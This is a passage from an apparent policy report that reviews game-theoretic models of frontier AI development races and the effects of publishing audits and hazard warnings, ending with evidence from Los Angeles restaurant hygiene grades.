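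Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the risk of disaster, and the teams without information, in the first column of results, are always the safest. But a frontier developer knows a good deal about its own models, so publishing an audit moves its rivals from the second column towards the third. That step can raise or lower the risk. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and capabilities are close together, public knowledge makes a disaster less likely. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in such conditions and to keep it private when enmity or the importance of capability is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

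Sharing the prize would also make public knowledge of capabilities safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the race model a pledge by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. If the two teams in the first row each pledge half, to causes they value as much as their own success, losing hurts them less and they behave as if their enmity were 0.5. With everyone's capability public, the chance of disaster then falls from 42 to 23 percent. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to leave such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

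### When luck can decide the winner

In *Racing to the precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. This is why two well-matched teams cut safety so deeply. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) by adding a parameter called decisiveness. When decisiveness is zero, every competitor is equally likely to win whatever it does, and as decisiveness rises, the more capable competitor becomes more likely to win.

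The role of luck can change whether a team gains by cutting safety, even when the teams know just as much about each other. If two equally capable teams with e = 1 both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If the higher score always wins, a team that cuts its safety level to 0.9 is certain to win and earns 0.9. If luck plays a large part, the same cut might raise its chance of winning only from 50 to 54 percent. It would then earn 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.49 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 it would earn with complete safety.

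Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race with low decisiveness is perfectly safe whatever the competitors know. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous condition, because a competitor that can't see its rivals' progress may wrongly believe it is behind and cut its safety work. Public knowledge prevents that mistake and becomes the most dangerous condition only when decisiveness is high. They advise that revealing capabilities seems to help at early, uncertain stages of a technology.

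They also let the losers' conduct affect the chance of disaster, since a company that finishes second can still cause an accident. Weaker competitors then take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each competitor gets a smaller share of the benefit of its own precautions, much like a country that cuts its carbon emissions, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. This second effect is stronger, so the overall risk goes up.

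Emery-Xu and colleagues support their version by pointing out that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results and still invest heavily in safety research. This evidence is rather weak, because companies publish results to win customers and staff, and a company can spend a lot on safety while spending less than it would without rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

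A lead in the real race may also become more decisive. A lead of a few weeks is worth little while customers can switch between several similar models. If AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, a small lead could grow by itself, and the race would become more like the one in *Racing to the precipice*. A summary that calms rivals this year could then alarm them a few years later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of investment timing, in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe ruins everyone. In that model, verification of research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. A more severe catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, because a company that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it.

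### When rivals can respond

In *Racing to the precipice*, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to the others' choices, whereas real developers watch each other for years. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

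*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing, and a firm that has stopped keeps earning money from the technology it already has. If the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. When the firms see each other's decisions immediately, both stop, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

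Delay changes the calculation. A firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that is still advancing, and remains exposed to disaster until the rival learns of the stop and follows. If the news travels too slowly, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race until disaster comes. For one version of the model, Fudenberg and Koh work out how fast news must arrive to rule this out. It must arrive at an average rate above

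rα/(λ − α + β),

where r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the rate at which disaster strikes while the race continues. Their example sets r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1, which gives a threshold of 1/15.

If the unit of time is a year, firms in this example could race forever only if a stop took more than 15 years, on average, to be discovered. The limit is this long because the danger is extreme. At λ = 1, the probability of disaster within a year is 63 percent, so a firm would rather stop even with only a slim hope that its rival will stop too. If λ were only just above α, the lowest value for which firms want to stop at all, the limit would still be five years, and audit reports would arrive well before then. Faster news still helps, because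 the distance by which firms overshoot the safer stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

Fast confirmation can also backfire when firms deeply distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. With the same numbers as before, the two can still stop together on a common date if news of a stop takes more than about two years and four months to arrive. If the news takes between about seven months and two years and four months, each firm does better to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm does better to stop first and count on a quick response. Two companies that relied on auditors to confirm a pause could get stuck in the same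 way, each waiting for the other's report. In this example, though, the problem arises only when firms put the chance that their rival is reasonable between roughly 7 and 12 percent.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time, choosing any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of it. Two firms are "pacing" when both advance at speed g, level with safety research. Whether they will do so depends on how dangerous it is to be ahead. With α and β defined as before, lasting pacing is impossible if the effective disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing at full speed is not an equilibrium if the rate is above (1 − g)α. Between the two values, either lasting pacing or full-speed racing can happen.

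Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden from its rival until the firm deploys its models, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of 1 − g for every unit of time its rival fails to notice, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts to race. As in the earlier example of promises kept over many releases, a firm gains more from cheating the longer it goes unnoticed. The next table applies their condition to invented numbers: safety research moves at half of full speed, α and β are again 0.5 and 0.25 a year, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year.

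| Chance of disaster in a year spent ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 11.8% | None is short enough |
| 12.2% | Just under 3 months |
| 13.9% | About 14 months |
| 18.1% | About 4½ years |
| Above 22.1% | Any lag |

The delay before firms learn of a rival's progress matters most when the danger is barely high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In that case, a yearly report on internal progress would come far too late. Faster news lets firms hold back under a wider range of conditions, so Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They mention METR as the kind of embedded evaluator that could track this progress.

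Such an evaluator would reveal information about capability, which makes closely matched teams reckless in *Racing to the precipice*. Teams in that model can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Here a firm can also use it to check that its rival is holding back, and to retaliate if it isn't. Prompt information makes restraint possible but not certain, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag unless the danger is very high. Two firms that expect each other to race may therefore do so even with perfect information.

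### How likely exposure must be

A separate group of models deals with safety information. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium. Pairs of developers race over many rounds. In each round, a developer either works safely at a cost of 1 or skips safety at no cost and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000.

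A developer that always skips safety has some probability d of losing everything in a disaster. In each round, there is also a probability q that others find out it is skipping safety and nobody uses its product. It then earns nothing for that round, and a safe rival takes the whole benefit of 4.

When the race is very long, the prize at the end hardly matters, and developers' payoffs come almost entirely from what they earn in each round. Before any disaster, those earnings are as follows:

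| | Rival is safe | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 1 | 0.6 + 2.4q |
| **Developer that skips safety earns** | 2.4(1 − q) | 2(1 − q²) |

Safe conduct tends to spread when a safe developer does better on average than an unsafe one against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1.6 + 2.4q to be greater than (1 − d)(4.4 − 2.4q − 2q²). If the disaster risk d is 40 percent, the chance of exposure q must exceed about 25 percent. If there is no disaster risk, exposure is the only deterrent and q must exceed about 49 percent. If unsafe conduct is never exposed, safe conduct tends to spread only when d is above about 64 percent.

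So an outside check doesn't need to catch every lapse. In a long race with a moderate risk of disaster, catching one unsafe round in four is enough, even though the penalty is only the loss of one round's income. If exposure also cost a developer its income in later rounds, a lower rate of discovery would be enough.

Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. When d is 40 percent, this strategy spreads even if q is zero, because the threat of losing a rival's restraint is enough without any public exposure. In the model, these developers can always see what their rival did last time, but in reality auditors or other outsiders would have to supply that information.

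Exposure has almost no effect on safety in a short race. If the race lasts only 100 rounds, the prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a round to the winner, far more than the market benefit of 4. Safe conduct then spreads only if the disaster risk is above roughly 78 percent. Raising the chance of exposure, q, from zero to one lowers that threshold by less than two percentage points, because a developer caught acting unsafely keeps its speed and its chance of the prize. The threshold rises with the number of competitors, reaching 94 percent with five developers.

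A harsher penalty would restore the effect. Suppose a developer caught skipping safety lost its claim to the prize, and the disaster risk was 60 percent. A 44 percent chance of being caught at some point during the race would then be enough for safe conduct to spread, even if the rival did not inherit the prize. In practice, such a penalty would mean a regulator that can keep a model off the market, rather than a fine or bad publicity. If companies believe a decisive breakthrough is a year or two away, published findings that lead only to fines or bad publicity probably won't change what they do.

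Han and colleagues also warn against too much monitoring. In the long race with a 40 percent disaster risk, safe conduct spreads once q passes 25 percent, but until q reaches about 41 percent, developers would earn more on average if they all skipped safety. They conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might hurt. This is a serious omission for the kind of accident that worries people about frontier AI.

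In this model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead place up to about a thousand developers on networks where each competes only with its neighbors. On a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of neighbors, the results barely change. On networks where a few developers have very many connections and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies.

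That would be convenient for auditors, who could start with the most prominent developers, but it probably applies better to the wider AI industry than to the frontier. The few companies at the frontier all compete with each other, so their situation is closer to the original model, where well-placed companies have no special influence.

None of these models includes an auditor as a player, redacted reports, or customers who read the reports and decide what to buy. Fudenberg and Koh mention an evaluator only as a way to shorten the lag, and Han and colleagues use a single probability of discovery to cover every step between an unsafe act and a lost sale. Because the probabilities of these steps multiply, the overall chance can be low even when each step looks fairly effective. If auditors caught unsafe work in 60 percent of rounds, the finding survived redaction in 70 percent of those cases,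 and customers then left half the time, the developer would lose its income in only 21 percent of rounds, which is below the 25 percent that the long race requires. The models also assume that nobody wrongly accuses a safe developer, and such errors would reduce the advantage of being careful.

### Race games with human players

Researchers have begun to test such models on people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose each round between a safe step, which moves them forward by 1 but costs them something, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5 at no cost but adds to their own risk of a setback. The players don't know in advance how many rounds the game will last. Whoever is ahead at the end wins the prize, and tied players share it. The setback risk applies only at the end and only to a winner, so a player who takes unsafe steps and loses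 faces no penalty for them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a game of this type. A rival's unsafe choice in one round strongly predicted an unsafe choice by the player in the next (regression coefficient 0.86, standard error 0.12). After controlling for the rival's choice, the player's own previous choice had almost no predictive value (coefficient 0.02, standard error 0.13). Players made slightly fewer unsafe choices when the maximum setback risk was higher, but the differences were not statistically significant in this analysis.

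This looks like the copying strategy in Han and colleagues' model, and it supports the worry that reports of careless conduct may spread that conduct. Copying would help if the reports showed safe conduct, since players whose rivals chose safely were more likely to choose safely themselves. But some of the pattern may not be copying, because both players could become bolder as a game goes on even if neither was paying attention to the other.

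Under these rules, a player's progress also reveals whether it skipped safety. If a player sees its rival move forward by 1.5, it knows the rival did so. Frontier developers can't infer this so easily, because a company may advance quickly through better research or more computing power while testing as carefully as before. Without safety information, its rivals may wrongly conclude that it reduced its testing and reduce their own in response.

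*Humans Are More Diverse* has frontier language models act as the players and finds that they follow more extreme policies than people do. Researchers therefore can't simply use a language model to predict how managers would react to a rival's audit.

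## A model of a lab deciding whether to publish a danger

The race models take what companies know about each other as given. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) instead considers a lab that has found evidence that its own model is dangerous and must decide whether to publish that evidence. A public warning would help others protect themselves, but a rival might take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The paper's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about the security flaws that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found.

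### The lab, the defenders and the rival

The lab knows whether its research has reached an advanced stage and whether its tests have produced verifiable evidence of a hazard, meaning a dangerous capability. Its rival knows neither. An advanced lab has a lead that the rival could still close. Advanced labs find hazards more often, but less advanced labs find them too.

A lab that finds a hazard can publish a warning or stay silent, while a lab that finds nothing must stay silent. The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no direct information about the lab's progress. The cost of preparing a warning varies from case to case and may include outside validation or removing details that would help attackers. Defenders then act on the warning, perhaps by patching the vulnerable software. The rival either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a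 training run.

Ding illustrates the model with the numbers below. Payoffs are in arbitrary units, and the single industry-wide accident would hurt both companies.

| Part of the model | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Chance that the lab finds a hazard | 20% |
| Chance that the lab is advanced | 70% if it finds a hazard, 10% if it doesn't |
| Cost of preparing a warning | Anything from 0 to 12, all equally likely |
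| What pursuit costs the lab | 3 if it is advanced, 1 if it isn't |
| What the rival gains by speeding up | 10 if the lab is advanced, nothing if it isn't |
| What speeding up costs the rival | 3, or 6 if there is a hazard |
| Chance of an accident before anyone reacts | 10% with a hazard, 2% without |
| How much defenders lower that chance after a warning | 3 percentage points |
| How much pursuit raises it when there is a hazard | 4 percentage points |

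The reporting return is the lab's benefit from publishing, before subtracting costs. Part of it is the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the lab itself, a reduction worth 0.75 units here. The rest is any outside reward, such as a subsidy, good publicity or legal protection.

### When a warning triggers pursuit

Without any news, the rival keeps to its schedule. There is a 22 percent chance that the lab is advanced, so if the rival sped up, it would gain 2.2 units on average but lose 3.6.

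A warning affects this calculation in two opposite ways. It proves that there is a hazard, which raises the cost of speeding up to 6 because haste is now more likely to cause an accident. It also makes it more likely that the lab is advanced. Since the rival would pay 6 for a chance of gaining 10, pursuit is worthwhile only if the lab is advanced with a probability of at least 60 percent. The general threshold is

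(c + h − g)/(G − g),

where c is the usual cost of speeding up, h the extra cost when there is a hazard, and G and g the rival's gains from speeding up against an advanced and a less advanced lab.

Labs choose whether to publish, and advanced labs have more to lose if the rival pursues. If labs instead published at random, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would always pursue. With a reporting return of 4, if the rival never pursued, every lab would publish whenever a warning cost less than 4 to prepare. Again, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, so the rival would want to pursue. If the rival always pursued, advanced labs would publish only when the cost was below 1, and other labs only when it was below 3. About 44 percent of warnings would then come from advanced labs, too few to make pursuit worthwhile.

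In equilibrium, the rival pursues after 60.61 percent of warnings, advanced labs report about 18 percent of the hazards they find, and less advanced labs report about 28 percent. At these rates, exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced labs, so the rival does equally well whether it pursues or not. A lab that would have to spend 3 units to publish a warning does so if it is less advanced but stays silent if it is advanced, even though the danger is the same.

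Real managers don't choose at random, but Ding's main results also hold in a version of the model where the cost of speeding up varies between rivals, so that some pursue and others don't. A warning triggers at least some pursuit whenever a hazard report picked at random would push a rival past its threshold. How often a warning triggers pursuit depends on how many advanced labs keep quiet.

### Rewards for reporting

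In the model, a larger reward for warning the public leads labs to issue more warnings, but each warning is also more likely to trigger pursuit.

| | Reporting return of 4 | Reporting return of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hazards that advanced labs report | 18.18% | 33.33% |
| Share of hazards that other labs report | 28.28% | 50.00% |
| Chance that a lab is advanced, given that it warns | 60.00% | 60.87% |
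| Chance of pursuit after a warning | 60.61% | 100% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 |

A higher return persuades more labs to publish, including advanced labs that used to keep quiet. If the rival's behavior stayed the same, more than 60 percent of warnings would now come from advanced labs, and pursuit would pay. So the rival pursues more often, which deters just enough advanced labs to bring the share back to 60 percent. This continues until pursuit is certain, which happens at a return of

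K + (1 − q)u(K − k)/(q − u),

where K and k are what pursuit costs advanced and less advanced labs, q is the chance that a lab with a hazard is advanced, and u is the rival's threshold. In the example this comes to 3 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 2/0.1, or 6.6. Below that point, doubling the return doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one triggers pursuit, so pursuit as a whole becomes four times as common.

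A regulator could easily miss this, because after raising a reward it would see more warnings, all of them accurate, from the same mix of labs as before. Ding therefore suggests comparing published warnings with confidential logs of everything the labs found, which an oversight body or outside evaluator could hold. The mix stays the same only if all rivals have the same threshold. If their thresholds differ, advanced labs' share of the mix rises a little with the reward, though less than it would if rivals did not respond.

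Defenders' reactions to each warning lower the accident risk by 3 points, but the risk rises by 4 points if the rival pursues. Warnings therefore make an accident less likely as long as the rival pursues less than 75 percent of the time, which happens when the reporting return is below 4.95. At a return of 4, each warning lowers the risk by about 0.6 points on average, but labs publish one in only about 4 percent of cases, so the overall effect is tiny. At a return of 7, each warning raises the risk by one point. Neither return moves the average risk far from the 3.6 percent it is before anyone reacts. These numbers only illustrate how the model works, and Ding does not estimate them from data.

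Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely. A lab then publishes only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, and it has to pay for the warning and accept any business it loses to a faster rival. It would not bear those costs if the warning made an accident more likely, so when it does publish, the defenders must reduce the risk by more than pursuit adds. With no reward in the example, the return is 0.75, the rival pursues after about 11 percent of warnings, and the risk falls by 0.0202 points.

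This guarantee fails if publishing brings the lab outside rewards, because the lab may then publish even if the warning raises the risk. It also fails if the warning and the pursuit affect different people. For example, a warning might protect the lab's own customers while pursuit endangers people whose losses don't affect the lab. Both conditions probably apply to frontier developers, because a dramatic warning brings a company attention from customers and investors, and no company would suffer all the harm from a catastrophe.

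When rewards are very low, with a return of 1 or less, all labs may also stay silent because each may expect its rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. Ding considers this less plausible than the outcome in which some labs publish warnings. A less advanced lab loses less from pursuit, so it has more reason to publish a warning, and its rival should realize that an unexpected warning probably came from such a lab.

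A modest reward can still do some good. Without a reward, labs warn too rarely because they ignore the harm an accident would do to others. In the example, the best outside reward is 1.725 units, which nearly doubles the reduction in risk to 0.0394 points. But if a lab's own stake in avoiding an accident is large enough, any reward makes things worse. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti reach a similar conclusion in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, about firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project. They find that promoting disclosure across the board may backfire when competition is severe, and that a moderate subsidy works best.

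### Confidential reports

A lab could also warn the defenders in private, so that the rival learns nothing. Ding adds this option to the case with a return of 4. The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so a private report lowers the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the lab's return is 3.75. Labs can still publish. With the private option available, pursuit after a public warning drops from 60.61 percent to 8.33 percent, and accident risk falls by 0.1593 points instead of 0.0244.

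The new rate of pursuit is 8.33 percent, which leaves advanced labs indifferent between public and confidential reporting. Going public gains them an extra 0.25 units but exposes them to pursuit, which loses them 3 units, so the two balance when the chance of pursuit is 0.25/3. If the chance were higher, every advanced lab would report in confidence. Only less advanced labs would then publish, so the rival would have no reason to pursue. If it were lower, every advanced lab that reported would do so in public, and the rival would always pursue. At 8.33 percent, about a third of the advanced labs that report choose the confidential channel. Public warnings still come from advanced labs 60 percent of the time, but labs of both kinds report more, and the share of hazards that reach defenders rises from 21 to 32 percent.

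If both channels earn the same reward, the confidential option also makes large rewards safe, because the advantage of going public stays at 0.25 units and pursuit stays at 8.33 percent however large the reward is. Applying Ding's formulas to the return of 7 shows accident risk falling by about 0.28 points, whereas public warnings alone raised it by 0.0767.

This result depends heavily on what the reward is. A government could pay the same subsidy for a confidential report as for a public one, but publicity goes only to companies that publish. If the reward in the first case were entirely publicity, a confidential report would be worth only 0.5 units to the lab. An advanced lab would do better to publish, since it would earn 4 and lose an average of 1.8 to pursuit. Nobody would use the confidential channel, so it would change nothing.

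### Compulsory reporting

Ding discusses compulsory reporting but does not calculate its effect on accident risk. The figures in this part extend the example and do not appear in the paper.

If labs had to publish every hazard, advanced labs could not stay silent. A report would mean a 70 percent chance that the lab was advanced, and the rival would always speed up. Accident risk would therefore change by 0.2 × (0.04 − 0.03), or +0.2 percentage points. If labs instead had to report every hazard in confidence, to the same defenders and with no leaks, the rival would never learn of it. Accident risk would then change by −0.2 × 0.03, or −0.6 percentage points.

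| Rule | Share of hazards reported | Pursuit after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only, return of 4 | 21% | 61% | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, with a narrower confidential option | 32% | 8% | −0.16 |
| Compulsory, public | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory, confidential | 100% | No public warnings | −0.60 |

The figure for compulsory publication depends heavily on the assumptions. If labs that find hazards were advanced 59 percent of the time instead of 70, no report would reach the rival's threshold, and publication would lower the risk by 0.6 points, as much as confidential reporting. The same would be true if haste were somewhat worse for the rival. And if defenders could cut the risk by 5 points, publication would lower it even if pursuit were certain. So the example suggests that compulsory publication could backfire, but not that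 it usually would.

The figure for confidential reporting is more robust. If one report in four leaked to the rival, the risk would still fall by 0.4 points, and three in four would have to leak before the benefit disappeared. Reaching the same defenders is the harder problem. A channel that excludes rivals will probably miss some of the people who most need the warning, because many of the companies that would have to fix their software compete with the lab or work closely with its competitors. Google, for instance, trains frontier models and also maintains a widely used browser.

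California's law already requires public summaries for new models and confidential reports to a state office on models used internally. That division fits this section's model well, though the confidential reports go to a state office rather than to the defenders who have to patch the software.

Compulsory rules may also affect which hazards labs find. Ding notes that a rule can change which tests companies run, and a company that must report every danger has a reason to look less hard. The example leaves out this effect because it holds the rate of discovery at 20 percent.

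### Warnings that reveal capabilities

In the model, a rival has to guess how advanced the lab is. In practice, rivals can often learn more from the warning itself. For example, Anthropic's April announcement included summaries of the AI model's benchmark results, so competitors could learn about its performance directly.

In this example, warnings reduce the accident risk more when they also reveal capability information. Suppose every warning revealed the lab's stage of research, and the reporting return were 4. The rival would pursue every advanced lab that warned and leave the others alone. Advanced labs would then report only about 8 percent of their hazards, while less advanced labs would report a third of theirs. The accident risk would fall by about 0.05 points, twice as much as before, because the rival would no longer pursue labs that were not ahead. Compulsory publication would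 lower the risk by 0.04 points instead of raising it by 0.2.

This is another extension of Ding's numbers, and it makes releasing capability information look better than it should, because the rival learns only which of two stages the lab has reached. A real benchmark result may also show that a neglected method works, which would make catching up easier and pursuit more attractive. And under a voluntary rule, defenders would hear least from the most advanced labs, whose models are the most likely to be dangerous.

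### When news of a lead discourages rivals

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, so chasing an advanced lab is worthwhile. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival from investing, and advanced labs would want to publish. Two papers that Ding cites study races of that kind. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) identify when revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) consider milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the leader is further ahead, and find that firms disclose them when the discouraging effect is stronger.

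In an earlier model, news of a rival's breakthrough can either lower or raise a firm's effort. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms competing for a patent that takes two breakthroughs to win. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and its costs rise with the square of its effort. When firms can see each other's progress, a firm without a breakthrough works less hard once its rival has made one, while a firm that already has a breakthrough works harder. Solving the equations for firms that put equal weight on present and future profits shows that effort falls by about 30 percent for the firm without a breakthrough and rises by about 76 percent for the firm with one.

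If progress is private, a firm that reveals its first breakthrough may discourage a rival that is still behind, but will spur on one that has caught up or later does. The firm also gives up an informational advantage, because the rival will then keep its own breakthrough secret. Kocourek finds that firms reveal a breakthrough at once only when research is hard enough that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. When research is easy, they never reveal it, and when the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would rather let the other go first. Firms also earn more on average when they can choose whether to reveal a breakthrough than when they have to or can't, although the model doesn't consider safety.

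*Strategic disclosure of intermediate research results* (Gill, 2008) adds that a leader sometimes publishes interim results to signal its commitment and push a rival out of the race, even though the rival may learn something useful from them.

Ding's assumption probably fits the current AI race better. A firm that loses a patent race gets nothing, so it has good reason to give up when it falls behind. An AI developer in second place still has customers and can hope to win more with its next release. The leading developers are also close together, and in Kocourek's model close rivals work harder. This could change if AI research became so automated that a lead kept growing. News of a large lead might then make some companies give up and leave the leader with less pressure to hurry.

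### Silence as bad news

A classic argument in economics implies that voluntary disclosure should leave very little hidden. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about how many apples are in a box, but may not lie. If the seller is silent, a sensible buyer assumes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have said so and charged more. A label promising at least six apples must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. So the seller does best to disclose the exact number, even when it is low.

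Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman hides is bad news, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman hides nothing that matters.

The argument works only if disclosure costs nothing, the audience knows that the other side has something to disclose, and whoever has good news wants the audience to hear it. None of these conditions holds in Ding's model. Warnings are expensive to prepare, and even if nobody ever pursued, labs with a return of 4 would report only a third of the hazards they found. The rival also can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a hazard or never found one, and 80 percent of labs have found nothing. At a return of 4, silence lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of a hazard from 20 percent to about 16 percent, so nobody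 punishes a lab for staying silent.

The third condition fails because the audience is a competitor. A seller with a full box wants buyers to know it is full, but an advanced lab wants its rival to think the lab is behind. Staying silent helps because the rival can't tell a silent advanced lab from the many labs with nothing to report.

Grossman and Milgrom's argument fits good audit results much better. A company with a clean audit wants customers to know about it and can easily publish the result once the auditors have finished. If customers know a company has received an audit report and chosen not to publish it, they should assume the report is bad. Companies with middling results would then publish too, so that customers don't mistake them for the worst. But customers often don't know whether there is a report. Since the White House timetable gives auditors no deadline, a company that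 says nothing in mid-2027 may be hiding a bad result or still waiting for its auditors to finish.

Ding's model covers only warnings of danger, so its results don't carry over directly to reports that a company's practices are sound. Such a report gives defenders nothing to fix. It also doesn't make haste look more dangerous, the effect that keeps the threshold for pursuit as high as 60 percent in the example. If a report left the rival's view of the danger unchanged, the rival would speed up once it put the chance that the lab was advanced above 36 percent. If rivals believed that well-run labs also tended to be the advanced ones, a clean audit could therefore trigger pursuit on weaker evidence of progress than a warning could. But the rival in this model cares only about the lab's progress, not how carefully the lab tests, so a clean audit cannot reassure it.

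In Milgrom's model, if the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Customers who read a one-page audit summary would be wise to assume the same if the company chose its contents.

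## What happened in other industries that publish safety results

The race and disclosure models use mostly invented numbers. Other industries have published safety results for decades, and in a few cases researchers could measure how firms responded. The most useful studies compare places or firms that received new information with similar ones that did not, to separate the effect of publication from changes that would have happened anyway.

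None of these industries closely matches frontier AI. They differ from it in how many firms compete, who is harmed when safety is poor, whether buyers can act on the results, and how much of the reward goes to the firm that gets there first.

| Field | Competitors | Who bears the harm | Can buyers act on the results? | Does being first pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurants | About 20,000 | Mostly diners | Yes, at the door | Hardly |
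| Heart surgery | Many hospitals | Patients, above all the sickest | Sometimes, but rarely in an emergency | No |
| Drug development | Many firms, but often few per disease | Patients | Mainly through doctors and regulators | Yes |
| Self-driving cars | Few | Riders and other road users | Barely, while companies share so little | Partly |
| Arms control | Usually two or a few countries | Both populations | There are no buyers | Often |
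| Frontier AI | A handful | Users for everyday faults, everyone for a catastrophe | Businesses can, for faults that affect them | Disputed |

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later inspectors began leaving a grade card after each visit. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Each city in the county could decide whether its restaurants had to display the card.

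*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where cities required restaurants to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at those with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group.

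Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3 percent, when restaurants had to display their grade cards. This figure is less certain because every restaurant inspected after January 1998 got a card, so the estimate relies mainly on comparing scores before and after the change. Inspectors' leniency also explains some of the rise. Once the cards were introduced, suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small fault to avoid giving them a B. But Jin and Leslie also found about 19 percent fewer faults in the buildings, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls, which are harder for an inspector to ignore.

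So publishing the results rewarded restaurants for being careful, and they seem to have responded. But the spike in scores at 90 suggests that the Los Angeles inspectors rounded up, even though they worked for the county. AI auditors whom a developer chooses and pays have more reason to be generous, and if their summaries report only a pass or a fail, they could likewise pass a company that fell just short.

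Where display was voluntary, scores rose by 3.25 points, nearly as much as where it was compulsory. Revenue rose by 3.3 percent at A restaurants, but Jin and Leslie could not distinguish the effect at B or C restaurants from that increase. They suggest that diners had heard the cards were compulsory, so they assumed a restaurant without one had not been inspected yet. An AI developer's customers could make the same mistake if it published no audit summary.

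Jin and Leslie also ask why restaurants had not posted their own scores before 1998. One answer they consider is that diners can't use a score until it has a standard format, which is an argument for the standardized summaries Brundage and colleagues want. Where people see the result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions by 12 percent at low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest.

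*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) argues that the 20 percent drop in hospital admissions for food-related illness credited to Los Angeles's restaurant grade cards was a coincidence. The drop is the most famous finding about the Los Angeles cards. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and the finding came up in most of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

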